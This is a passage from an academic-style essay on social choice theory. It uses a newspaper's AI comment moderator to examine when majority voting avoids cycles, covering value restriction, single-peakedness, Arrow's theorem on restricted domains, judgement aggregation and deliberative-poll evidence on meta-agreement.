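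Elsholtz and List prove that majority voting produces a cycle if and only if some three options meet a general version of this condition, which they attribute to Miller. The sociologist Scott Feld and the political scientist Bernard Grofman, and later Michel Regenwetter and co-authors, also studied majority rule through net counts. In their terms, a profile can avoid a cycle over three options in two ways. The first is net value restriction, where the rankings left with a positive surplus are themselves value-restricted. This happens whenever a, b and c do not all have the same sign. Otherwise, there may be a net preference majority, where one ranking has more than half of the total surplus.

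A net preference majority need not be an actual majority. Suppose four stakeholders hold LMH, four hold MHL, two hold LHM and one holds HLM. The net counts are 4 for LMH, 2 for MHL and 1 for HLM. LMH has more than half of the total of 7, so it is the majority ranking, although only four of the eleven stakeholders hold it. The profile is not value-restricted, because all three clockwise rankings are present.

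With five people, violations of value restriction are much more common than majority cycles. They can rank three options without ties in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways, of which 2,460 violate value restriction and 540 produce a cycle. With three people, both numbers are 12, because a violation requires each person to hold a different one of the three rankings that form a cycle, which leaves no one whose ranking could break it.

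The weaker conditions depend on how many people hold each ranking. In the group of seven, if one of the two people who hold MLH changes to HLM, the cycle returns. Value restriction's guarantee holds however people move among the rankings on a safe list. Elsholtz and List suggest that there may be no appealing generalisation of Sen's condition based only on which rankings occur. A newspaper that cannot show that its stakeholders' rankings come from a safe list therefore has to count how many stakeholders hold each ranking.

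### How much a safe list excludes

A single-peaked list on a fixed axis contains at most 2^(m−1) rankings of m options. Value restriction allows somewhat more, but still only a small part of all m! possible rankings:

| Options (m) | All rankings (m!) | Single-peaked | Largest safe list | Largest safe list as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 17% |
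| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 | 0.56% |

The last two sizes are recent results that required a supercomputer. Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023), in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, confirmed that 100 is the maximum for seven options. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, found the list of 224 and proved that no list for eight options is longer. Earlier surveys, including the one by Elkind and colleagues, give only a lower bound of 222 for eight options. Akello-Egwell and colleagues note that rounding 4 × 5^((m−3)/2) up to a whole number gives every maximum in the table, but nobody knows whether the pattern continues.

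Johnson conjectured that no safe list could be longer than a single-peaked one, but he and Abello disproved this six years later, as Zhou and Markström (2025) recount in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*. Dropping the common axis while keeping "never third" for every three options does not allow a longer list, because such lists also contain at most 2^(m−1) rankings. Raz later proved that the maximum length of a safe list grows no faster than cᵐ for some constant c. The number of possible rankings, m!, grows faster than that, so the share of them that a safe list can contain falls towards zero as options are added.

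The extra rankings in the longest lists also come at a price. With four options, one list of nine is

1-2-3-4, 1-3-2-4, 1-3-4-2, 3-1-2-4, 3-1-4-2, 3-4-1-2, 3-4-2-1, 4-3-1-2 and 4-3-2-1.

It includes two exactly opposite rankings, but nobody may rank option 2 first or option 3 last. If the options were four strictness levels, the newspaper would have to assume that level 2 is no one's favourite. The list of 224 excludes more options from first and last place. In the version Leedham-Green and colleagues print, options 5 to 8 never come first and options 1 to 4 never come last.

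Puppe proves that a safe list of rankings must be single-peaked if it has three properties: every option is first in at least one ranking, two of the rankings are exact opposites, and one can move between any two rankings by swapping neighbouring options one pair at a time without leaving the list. The list that combined human editors with three AI settings has the first two properties but lacks the third, because moving the editors from top to bottom would require rankings that put them in the middle, and the list has none. Value restriction therefore offers nothing beyond single-peakedness where opinion varies gradually between two extremes and any option might be someone's favourite.

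There is also no single safe list that everyone could adopt as the default. For seven options, Akello-Egwell and colleagues counted 171,870,480 safe lists that cannot take another ranking and remain safe, even after treating lists that differ only in the options' labels as the same. Some of these lists contain only four rankings. The newspaper would need a reason to expect all its stakeholders' rankings to come from the same list.

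These figures measure how much a safe list leaves out, not how likely people are to hold the excluded rankings. Most of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight strictness levels are presumably ones that nobody would defend. But for a bounded role to guarantee safe majority voting over eight policies, its purpose, its standards or the good sense of the people it affects must rule out more than 99% of the possible rankings.

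### Two opposed camps

Preferences can satisfy Sen's condition even when people disagree. The previous section's two camps ranked the five strictness levels in exactly opposite orders. A Condorcet cycle requires three different rankings, and the camps have only two, so their preferences are value-restricted whatever the size of each camp.

The profile stays value-restricted when a third group joins whose members all share one ranking, whatever that ranking is. Over any three levels, the two camps supply one clockwise ranking and one anticlockwise ranking. The third group adds at most one more, so the profile can't contain all three clockwise rankings or all three anticlockwise ones. Suppose the camps have 40 members each and the third group has 21. The camps cancel each other out on every pair, so the majority ranking is the third group's, even though that group has only 21 of the 101 members.

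## What limiting a role does to a set of rankings

A bounded role can limit a choice in three ways. It can remove options, as when the AI moderator may hold comments back but not close the comment pages. It can remove stakeholders, as when the newspaper counts only its registered readers. Or it can change the question, so that people rank the settings by how well each one moderates instead of by how much they want it. Removing options or stakeholders doesn't change how the remaining stakeholders order the remaining options, but changing the question may change every ranking.

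### Removing options or stakeholders

Elkind and colleagues call a condition hereditary if it still holds whenever options or voters are removed. Single-peakedness and value restriction are both hereditary. Single-peakedness still holds because deleting an option from the newspaper's axis cannot create a valley among the remaining options, and removing a stakeholder only takes away a ranking. Value restriction also still holds, because the remaining stakeholders rank any three remaining options as they did before.

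Creating either condition by removing options is harder. The newspaper has to remove at least one option from every offending set, meaning any three options over which three stakeholders form a Condorcet cycle. The stakeholders who disagreed only about the top three of 20 policies have one offending set. Removing any of the other 17 policies changes nothing, while removing any of the top three makes the whole profile single-peaked. A sensible newspaper would drop the policies that no one likes and keep the top three, so the cycle would remain. A role that kept five of the 20 policies at random would keep all three disputed ones less than 1% of the time, but nobody designs a role at random.

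To break an offending set by removing stakeholders, the newspaper must choose one of the three rankings in the cycle and exclude everyone who holds it. If 50 people hold LMH, 50 hold MHL and one holds HLM, excluding the one who holds HLM is enough. If the numbers are 34, 33 and 34, it must exclude at least 33 people.

Breaking all the cycles does not guarantee that the rankings are single-peaked. The two stakeholders who rank four options D-A-B-C and D-C-B-A would still have no common axis unless the newspaper removed one more option or one of the two people.

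Removing options to make preferences single-peaked is even harder if the axis has to be the moderator's own strictness scale. Suppose a stakeholder who dislikes half-measures ranks the five strictness levels 5-1-4-2-3. Elkind and colleagues describe an efficient method for finding the largest set of options on which everyone's preferences are single-peaked along a given axis. For this stakeholder alone, the largest sets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. The newspaper can't keep levels 1 and 5 along with any level between them, because he ranks every middle level below both.

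The alternative is to exclude everyone whose ranking has a valley on the dial. This is easy to compute but hard to defend, because the shape of someone's ranking has nothing to do with how much a newspaper's moderation affects them. The newspaper might reasonably exclude people only if its moderation doesn't affect them.

Removing options or stakeholders never destroys these two conditions, but removing a stakeholder can create a majority cycle. Removing options cannot, because it leaves the vote on every remaining pair unchanged. Elkind and colleagues give an example that amounts to four people ranking the settings light (L), medium (M) and heavy (H) as LMH, LMH, MHL and HLM. Light beats medium 3–1 and ties with heavy, so no setting beats light. If one of the two people who rank the settings LMH is removed, majorities of the remaining three prefer light to medium, medium to heavy and heavy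 to light.

### A cycle behind a unanimous favourite

Removing options can expose an existing cycle but cannot create a new one. Suppose option a has human editors read every comment before publication, and options b, c and d are light, medium and heavy AI moderation. Three stakeholders rank them a-b-c-d, a-c-d-b and a-d-b-c.

| Vote | a-b-c-d | a-c-d-b | a-d-b-c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against any other | a | a | a | a wins 3–0 |
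| b against c | b | c | b | b wins 2–1 |
| c against d | c | c | d | c wins 2–1 |
| d against b | b | d | d | d wins 2–1 |

With all four options available, the choice is very easy. But if the newspaper defines the AI moderator's role, that role excludes a, because a moderator doesn't decide whether to hire editors. The remaining three options then form a cycle.

The wider profile already violated value restriction because of b, c and d. Every other set of three satisfies the condition, since it includes a, which nobody ranks second or third. The cycle did no harm while a was available, because the newspaper did not need to rank the options below it. If the newspaper could never have afforded the editors, the role did not cause the conflict. But a survey that asked readers only for their favourite option would have shown perfect agreement and no sign of the cycle. Elkind and colleagues give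 a similar example with six voters, in which nothing beats either of two options and the other three form a cycle.

A tighter role can also hide a conflict. If the newspaper permits only two of the three AI settings, one of them wins 2–1. But whoever writes the list of permitted settings has picked the winner, just as the chair of a meeting can by choosing the order of votes. Anyone who defends bounded roles by pointing to an orderly vote within the role therefore also has to explain why it contains those options and not others.

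### Changing the question

A person's answer to one question does not logically constrain her answer to another. Two readers may both rank the settings LMH by what they want all things considered and still disagree about which setting moderates best. A change of question is therefore not hereditary. It can turn a cycle into agreement or agreement into a cycle. Suppose three readers all want light moderation because they enjoy a quarrel. Asked which setting moderates best, they might answer LMH, MHL and HLM, which form a cycle.

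A guarantee is possible only if the subject of the new question limits stakeholders to a safe list of possible rankings. The next section is about whether a shared purpose can do this.

### Roles that decide yes or no

At the extreme, a role leaves only two options. Single-peakedness and value restriction then hold automatically, because violating either requires at least three. Arrow's theorem also requires at least three options, and with two, majority rule meets all five of his conditions.

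In 1952, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is also the only rule for two options that meets three further conditions. Anonymity means that the result depends on how many people vote each way, not on who they are. Neutrality means that if everyone switches their vote, the result switches too. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or ahead and somebody changes their vote in its favour, it wins.

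To prove this, suppose equal numbers of people vote to publish a comment and to hold it back. If everyone switches sides, the numbers are still equal, so by anonymity the result stays the same. By neutrality the result must also reverse, so it can only be a tie. If one person who had abstained now votes to publish, "publish" wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as its lead grows, so the rule is majority rule.

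The newspaper's moderator seems to fit this case well, since it either publishes a comment or holds it back. But it decides about many comments, and people may care about the overall pattern. Suppose five readers vote on three comments:

| Reader | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | publish | hold | hold | 1 of 3 |
| B | hold | publish | hold | 1 of 3 |
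| C | hold | hold | publish | 1 of 3 |
| D | publish | publish | publish | 3 of 3 |
| E | publish | publish | publish | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | publish | publish | publish | |

Each comment passes by 3 votes to 2, yet three of the five readers disagree with most of the decisions. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If each reader prefers the policy that matches their own view on more comments, a majority would rather hold all three comments than publish them.

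Majority votes over policies can still form a cycle when a role makes only yes-or-no decisions. Here, holding everything beats publishing everything, which beats publishing only the first two comments, which beats publishing only the first, which beats holding everything, each by 3 votes to 2.

Voting comment by comment still has an advantage. In the example, publishing everything matches 9 of the readers' 15 views, while holding everything matches only 6. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) uses this measure of success in a model of AI alignment where developers see only a sample of people's views on a sample of issues. If each issue has two outcomes, a majority vote on a large enough sample comes close to the best possible average agreement. For three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu proves impossibility results that resemble Arrow's.

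The yes-or-no form is therefore safest when each decision can be judged on its own. If stakeholders care about whether comment 17 appears and not about how the newspaper treats other comments, there is little reason to object to majority rule.

### Judgements that must fit together

Some decisions cannot stand alone because the reasons for one decision are themselves matters for a vote. Suppose the newspaper sends disputed comments to a panel of three judges. The house rule is that the newspaper removes a comment if and only if it is both false and harmful. All three judges accept the rule, and they vote as follows:

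| | Is it false? | Is it harmful? | Should the newspaper remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority is not, because under its own rule the panel should remove the comment it has just voted to keep. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this "doctrinal paradox" in their work on courts. List (2002) illustrates it in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* with three judges deciding whether a defendant has broken a contract.

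The panel would remove the comment if it voted only on the two reasons and derived the decision from them, but would keep it if it voted only on removal. List notes that these procedures can give opposite results. Either would narrow the panel's job, and again the person who defines the job may settle the outcome. If the panel votes only on removal, the newspaper also can't tell the comment's author which of the two requirements the comment failed to meet.

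Three judges can hold 4³ = 64 combinations of views on the two reasons, and only six of these produce the paradox. But as with Arrow's theorem, the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that, for linked judgements like these, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat the judges alike, give a complete and consistent set of answers, and be systematic. A systematic procedure bases the group's answer to each question only on how people answer that question, and does so in the same way for every question. Systematicity is stronger than Arrow's independence condition because it also forbids treating reasons differently from conclusions.

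The panel's votes prove the result for three judges. The statements "it is false", "it is harmful" and "the comment should stay" each have the support of exactly two judges, so a procedure that is systematic and treats the judges alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the house rule, and so does rejecting them, because the comment is then removed even though it was declared not false.

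Cycles are a special case of this problem. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, treat a ranking as a set of linked yes-or-no judgements. Here the judgements are whether light is better than medium, medium better than heavy, and heavy better than light. Transitivity rules out two of the eight possible sets of answers, all yes and all no. The three original stakeholders each answer consistently, but the majority answers yes to all three questions. So the newspaper can't avoid a cycle by splitting a choice among three settings into yes-or-no questions.

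As with rankings, the remedy is to restrict the views that people hold. List's condition, unidimensional alignment, requires that the judges can be lined up so that, for each question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. If the number of judges is odd, the majority's answers match those of the middle judge, because she is always on the larger side. Her views are consistent, so the majority's are too. If the number is even, the group adopts whatever the two middle judges agree on, and any question on which they differ is a tie.

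The panel fails this test. Judge 3 disagrees with the other two about whether the comment is false, judge 2 about whether it is harmful, and judge 1 about whether to remove it. Each judge would therefore have to stand at an end of the line, but there are only two ends. If judge 3 instead found the comment neither false nor harmful, the order 1, 2, 3 would work, and the majority would agree with judge 2 that the comment is false but harmless and should stay.

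Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Dietrich and List give several weaker conditions, the most general of which extends Sen's value restriction to judgements. Such conditions can work because any two majorities share a member. If the panel calls the comment false and harmful but votes to keep it, then for each pair of those views, at least one judge must hold both. The paradox therefore cannot arise if no judge would ever call a comment false and want to keep it.

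An editorial guideline could bring this about by declaring every falsehood harmful. The role's standards would then create the structure that majority voting needs, but the judges would no longer have any say over whether a false comment does harm.

Dietrich and List also strengthen the case for majority voting where such conditions hold. They show, without assuming positive responsiveness as May does, that on a large class of domains only majority voting can give consistent results, treat people alike and not favour accepting a statement over rejecting it. If majority voting is inconsistent on one of these domains, no procedure meets all three requirements.

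### Arrow's theorem on smaller domains

Ruling out most rankings is not always enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Suppose all stakeholders agree that switching moderation off is the worst of four options but may rank the other three in any way. With ties allowed, this leaves 13 of the 75 possible rankings. Any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence on this domain still has a dictator. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) uses an example of this form to make the same point.

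The number of excluded rankings is therefore a poor guide to whether a domain is safe. Without ties, this domain has six rankings, while the largest safe domain for four options has nine. The smaller domain is unsafe because it still allows every ranking of light, medium and heavy. The same goes for the example in which everyone puts human editors first. If stakeholders may rank the other three options in any way, replacing majority voting with another rule won't avoid the problem without breaking one of Arrow's other conditions.

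In 1979, Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved that weak Pareto and independence together still imply a dictator when rankings are restricted, if the domain is "saturating". Their result applies when each stakeholder may hold any ranking from the same list. A pair of options is contested if the list contains more than one ranking of the pair, and a set of three options is free if the list allows every possible ranking of the three. The list is saturating if it has at least two contested pairs and any two contested pairs are connected by a chain of free sets of three, each sharing two options with the next.

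To see why, suppose that a, b and c are free, and so are b, c and d. By Arrow's theorem, each set has a dictator. Both sets contain b and c, and if the dictators were different people, they would sometimes disagree about that pair. They couldn't both get their way, so they must be the same person. Repeating this argument along the chain shows that the same person dictates every contested pair. Everybody agrees on the uncontested pairs, so by weak Pareto the dictator gets his way there too.

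Many domains with a good deal of structure are saturating. Suppose the newspaper can vary both the moderator's strictness and how long it holds suspicious comments, so each policy is a point in a plane with these two coordinates. Each stakeholder has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Le Breton and Weymark show that Arrow's result holds on this domain, even though it resembles a natural extension of single-peakedness. Take three policies that lie on a circle. Someone whose ideal point is at the centre is indifferent between them, and moving that point slightly can produce any ranking of the three, depending on the direction. Any three policies that are not on a straight line lie on some circle, so even a role with only three such policies can leave every ranking possible.

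Some structured domains escape Arrow's impossibility result. If people want more of each of two quantities and would trade one for the other at a constant rate, their preferences differ only in that rate. Society can adopt the median person's rate and satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. With three or more quantities, a domain of this kind is saturating.

Le Breton and Weymark conclude that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds on the economic domains they survey, except where the options lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Their results are more mixed for rules that only have to choose from the available options, not rank them all. A newspaper needs something closer to this second kind of rule, so their conclusion about rankings may be somewhat too pessimistic for a role with a single decision to make.

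### Escaping the theorem on paper

A domain may also satisfy Arrow's conditions without giving stakeholders much say in the decision. Suppose an advertiser always ranks closing the comment pages first, a readers' representative always ranks it last, and either may rank the three AI settings in any order. One rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions always puts closing the pages last and lets the advertiser alone rank the three settings. The advertiser is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the rule puts his first choice last, but the readers' representative has no influence over how the comment pages run.

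Le Breton and Weymark show that the problem goes beyond an awkward choice of rule. On a saturating domain, one person must decide every pair that no stakeholder's list of possible rankings settles in advance, even if the lists differ between stakeholders.

Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, studies the case where one stakeholder's ranking is known beforehand and everyone else's can vary. The fixed ranking might belong to the person who designs the procedure, or to someone whose religious convictions rule out any other. Such domains escape Arrow's theorem, but Nguyen proves that for any three options, if the other rankings have no ties, either the fixed stakeholder always gets his way on at least one pair or some other person always gets her way on all three.

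The other stakeholders can keep some influence. Suppose the newspaper's owner has a fixed ranking of six policies. The newspaper could split the ranking into top, middle and bottom pairs, let all the stakeholders vote by majority on the order within each pair, and follow the owner on everything else. With three or more stakeholders, this meets Arrow's remaining conditions, because no cycle can form within a pair. But the vote settles only 3 of the 15 comparisons, and one of the owner's two favourites always wins. Larger groups would not help, because Nguyen's result implies that one other person decides the whole order within any group of three where the owner decides nothing.

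Nguyen also shows that n stakeholders can each decide a pair of their own if there are at least 2n − 1 options. With three stakeholders and five options, the construction lets the fixed stakeholder decide eight of the ten pairs and the other two people decide one each. The fixed stakeholder's favourite always comes first.

Nguyen sees no obvious reason to privilege one person's preferences in this way, but finds it more plausible that an objective standard should set the broad order and leave people to fill in the gaps. A bounded role could supply such a standard. For example, the law might place every lawful moderation policy above every unlawful one. If only two policies were lawful, the stakeholders could choose between them by majority vote. If three or more were lawful, and the stakeholders might rank those in any order, Arrow's theorem would apply again to the choice among them.

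## Whether a shared purpose gives stakeholders a common scale

The law leaves stakeholders free to rank the lawful moderation policies in any order, but a role's purpose might do more. People who all want the comment pages to be fit for discussion have something in common when they compare the moderator's settings, and a defender of bounded roles can build an argument on it:

1. The role has a purpose, and every stakeholder accepts it.
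2. The purpose fixes one scale of performance, and everyone places the options on it in the same order.
3. Stakeholders rank the options as judges of how well each does the job, leaving their wider interests aside.
4. Each stakeholder has a favourite point on the scale and ranks options lower the further they lie from it on either side.
5. Therefore the profile is single-peaked.

The argument is valid because Black's condition requires only a common order of the options and a single peak for each stakeholder. The purpose and the judge's standpoint serve only as reasons to believe that stakeholders share that order and have single peaks.

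A bounded role has a stated purpose by definition, but people can accept its wording without meaning the same thing by it. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, observe that political opponents often all appeal to "equality" while disagreeing about what it is. Stakeholders could easily disagree about "fit for discussion" in the same way. The newspaper can publish a definition of abuse with worked examples, which is a real advantage of a narrow job over politics at large. Still, some stakeholders may reject the definition, and then they no longer accept the purpose.

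### Better and worse, or lighter and stricter

The "scale" in the argument could mean a scale of merit, from bad moderation to good, or a scale of strictness, from light moderation to heavy.

When options are ranked on a scale of merit, everyone prefers the highest. Ottonelli and Porello make this point about political debate. If people agree on a single value, and on how far each policy serves it, they will all rank the policies in the same order. Their preferences are then single-peaked only because they are unanimous. Some AI roles may be like this. For example, everyone affected by a system that reads handwritten postcodes wants it to read them as accurately as possible.

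More often, people share an aim and disagree about the facts. Suppose the three stakeholders all want the moderator to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and estimate the number per 100 comments as follows:

| Setting | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Third stakeholder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Heavy | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6.3 |

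The stakeholders share a purpose and a measure of success, and none has an ulterior motive, but their rankings (LMH, MHL and HLM) still form the familiar majority cycle.

A defender can fairly reply that the newspaper could run all three settings on the same thousand comments and count the mistakes. If the stakeholders agree on what a mistake is, their rankings should then converge. Without a test, the newspaper can average their estimates of how many mistakes each setting makes, which puts medium first. Averaging makes sense because all three are estimating the same quantity. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that take only rankings as input. But averaging estimates gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate, just as averaging favourites does. The third stakeholder could put heavy first by claiming that heavy makes no mistakes and medium makes nine.

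Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, explain that Arrow's book treats two situations under the heading of similarity. In Black's, people see the options along a common dimension but may rank them differently. In the "idealist position", which Arrow traced to Rousseau's general will and Kant's moral imperative, everyone shares the same preferences about what society should do. In his second edition, Arrow added Condorcet's theory of juries, which he called "a stochastic version of the idealistic position". On the usual reading of that theory, jurors all want the correct verdict but have different information. The three stakeholders with their error estimates are much like jurors, so if their role avoids Arrow's impossibility result, it does so because it fits the idealist position rather than Black's case.

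Stakeholders can share a scale of strictness and still have different favourite levels. An AI system again has an advantage over a political programme here, because its developers can guarantee the order of the options. They can build the moderator so that level 4 holds back every comment that level 3 does, and some more. But this scale comes from the strictness setting rather than the role's purpose, since good moderation doesn't mean being as strict or as lenient as possible. Ottonelli and Porello argue that people who share a dimension but have different favourites must be balancing two opposed values, such as open discussion and protection from abuse. They add that the profile is single-peaked only if ranking the options by one value exactly reverses their ranking by the other. A role with several standards may well fail that requirement, as the next section shows.

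### Answering as a judge

One objection to the third premise is that people's own interests influence their judgment of what good moderation is. A reader who posts insults may sincerely believe that light moderation is best. But people can sometimes separate what they want from what makes moderation good, just as a teacher can give a good mark to an essay she finds disagreeable. The newspaper can also ask people for their reasons and notice when those reasons have nothing to do with moderating.

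Even if the reply succeeds and the judge's standpoint limits the reasons people may give, each premise about rankings still needs its own support. The third stakeholder ranks medium last because nobody knows what it will let through, which is a reason a judge could give. Barberà and colleagues recount that Arrow also examined the opposite motive, in an economy where people care only about their own share of the goods. Selfishness rules out many preferences, yet Arrow argued that his impossibility result still holds, and Julian Blau later repaired the proof. In that case, knowing what kind of motive people have was not enough to avoid the impossibility. Impartial judges may have more in common than selfish consumers do, but what they have in common still has to be shown.

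### Dips along the scale

Ottonelli and Porello discuss Jonathan Aldred's counterexample to the premise that each ranking has a single peak. A person might agree that hair length is the relevant dimension and still prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between. The standard answer is that he is really judging by how young or "cool" the haircut looks, rather than by length, and medium-length hair scores badly on that. A defender of the premise could similarly say that the third stakeholder is judging the moderator's settings by how predictable they are, so he hasn't adopted the common scale.

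That may be a fair description of him, but it robs the argument of its force. If anyone whose preferences dip in the middle must be using some other scale, then single-peaked rankings are the only proof that people share a scale, and nobody can use the shared scale to predict the rankings. Ottonelli and Porello describe the difficulty as one of timing, because until people rank the options, all anyone knows is that they are using the same words.

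Evidence about the options themselves would be better support. If each step up the dial removes less additional abuse and more additional harmless comments than the step before, anyone who weighs those two effects at a constant rate will have a single-peaked ranking. The newspaper could check last year's comments for this pattern. Finding it would help explain why most people might have single peaks, though it wouldn't address the third stakeholder's complaint, which is about something else.

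### Weighing one's own values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that learning a reward function from people's choices is suitable only in narrow contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against each other on one measure. That measure belongs to one person and gives her only the complete ranking that Arrow already assumed, so it is not the common scale that the argument needs.

Completing people's rankings can even create a cycle. Suppose one stakeholder ranks the settings light, medium, heavy, and a second ranks them medium, heavy, light. A third prefers heavy to light but can't decide where medium belongs. Medium beats heavy 2–0, heavy beats light 2–1, and light and medium tie 1–1, so medium is the only unbeaten setting. Now the newspaper narrows the role, and the third stakeholder finds that he can weigh his values and place medium. If he puts it first or second, medium beats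 both other settings. If he puts it last, light beats medium, medium beats heavy, and heavy beats light, which is a cycle.

### Agreement reached by talking

A defender might concede that a stated purpose does not by itself give stakeholders a common scale, but claim that discussing the purpose would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate the norms, so discussion is already part of their proposal.

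Political theorists call this idea meta-agreement, or agreement on which dimension a dispute is about. Ottonelli and Porello trace it to a 1992 article by David Miller and to later work by Jack Knight and James Johnson. John Dryzek and Christian List then divided the process into three steps. First, discussion leads people to see the issue in terms of one dimension, because they have to give reasons that others can accept. Next, they agree on where the options lie along that dimension. Finally, each person forms preferences that are single-peaked along it.

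List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) illustrate the steps with energy policy in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. People discussing power stations may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares mostly about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal last. List and colleagues also allow that people may reach the same result more superficially, by copying rankings from politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings are nearly single-peaked, the copied rankings will be too.

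On this view, a bounded role would give people a head start, since its purpose already suggests what the discussion is about.

### Thirteen issues before and after a weekend

List and colleagues tested the theory with data from Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question panels of competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. Nine polls in the United States, Australia and Britain supplied rankings on 13 issues, with three to five options each and between 132 and 343 participants.

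Full single-peakedness is too much to expect from so many people, so List and colleagues measured how close they came:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of participants and m is the size of the largest group whose rankings are all single-peaked on one axis. The researchers used whichever axis fitted the most participants, so S can't be zero. Without ties, any ranking of k options is single-peaked on 2^(k−1) of the k! possible axes. The axes therefore fit that fraction of the participants on average, and the best axis fits at least as many. This makes the minimum S 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five. The newspaper's three original stakeholders score 67%, the lowest possible.

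| Issue | Options | Minimum S | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies (average of six Texas polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Goals for electricity supply (average of three Texas polls) | 4 or 5 | 33% or 13% | 31% | 42% |
| Passenger service at New Haven airport | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
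| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The British figures can lie below the minimum because some participants ranked options equally. S rose by an average of 10 percentage points across all 13 issues, and the researchers roughly estimated that the change was statistically significant on nine. Nearly all of the improvement came on issues that had received little or moderate public attention. On the three prominent issues (the airport and the two questions about heads of state), S fell slightly on average. List and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people have already discussed prominent issues a good deal.

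Participants' agreement on their favourite option fell on nine of the 13 issues. List and colleagues measured this agreement by adding up the squares of each option's share of first places. In one Texas poll, 99 of the 146 people with a recorded favourite wanted new wind or solar plants at the start of the process. By the end, first places were spread much more widely, with 96 for conservation, 61 for fossil fuels, 32 for wind or solar and 17 for buying electricity from elsewhere. S nevertheless rose from 39% to 52%.

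Learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues where the questionnaires tested knowledge, S rose by 15 points among the participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among the rest. On the prominent issues, it rose by 8 points in the better-informed group and fell by 11 in the other. The better-informed participants may differ in other ways too, but an experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that discussion itself raised S. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each group, the rise in S on tax revenue came largely or entirely when that group discussed it.

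These results are encouraging for bounded roles in one respect. Few people have thought much about how strict a comment filter should be, so a weekend's discussion might help on that issue. The figures for New Haven's tax revenue are less encouraging. The options there had an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. Yet before the discussion, only 52% of participants had rankings that were single-peaked on that order, where the minimum for any set of strict rankings is 33%.

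Even after deliberation, no issue scored above 81%, and one of the Texas lists of goals reached only 33%. Falling short of full single-peakedness need not cause cycles. List and colleagues found that, in a million randomly generated profiles with three options, a Condorcet winner became more likely as S rose. In the polls, every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend (counting an option that tied with another as unbeaten). The participants came closer to single-peakedness, but the polls contain no case in which discussion produced a majority winner where there had been none.

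It is also hard to tell whether they reached meta-agreement. In several Texas polls, the best-fitting axis had fossil-fuel plants at one end, purchased electricity at the other, and renewables and conservation in the middle. This order is hard to interpret as a trade-off between cost and the environment. A simpler explanation is that most people ranked fossil-fuel plants or purchased electricity last, which would make many rankings single-peaked on this axis whatever dimension they had in mind.

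### Doubts about meta-agreement

Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may bring preferences closer to single-peakedness, but argue that meta-agreement is a bad explanation for this and a bad goal. Meta-agreement requires everyone to attach the same meaning to the key words, believe the same facts about each option and see the same two values as opposites. Although advocates present it as a modest alternative to consensus, people could more easily agree on a ranking for different reasons. Meta-agreement also recasts differences as a contest between two poles and makes it easier for the majority to call anyone with an unusual ranking irrational.

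Much of this criticism applies less to a comment filter than to a nation's politics. A newspaper can define its terms and test its settings, and nobody's view of the good life depends on sharing its definition of spam. But the last criticism still applies, because a newspaper convinced that strictness is the only issue will find the third stakeholder's ranking unreasonable when he just never agreed that strictness was the only issue.

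Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations of deliberation in which participants revise their rankings in response to one another's and may rank options equally. When ties are possible, they argue, single-plateaued preference, which lets neighbouring options on the axis share first place, replaces single-peakedness as the relevant condition. Deliberation tended to bring the simulated groups closer to this pattern, though Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that meta-agreement does not explain why. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to make previously coherent group preferences incoherent. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

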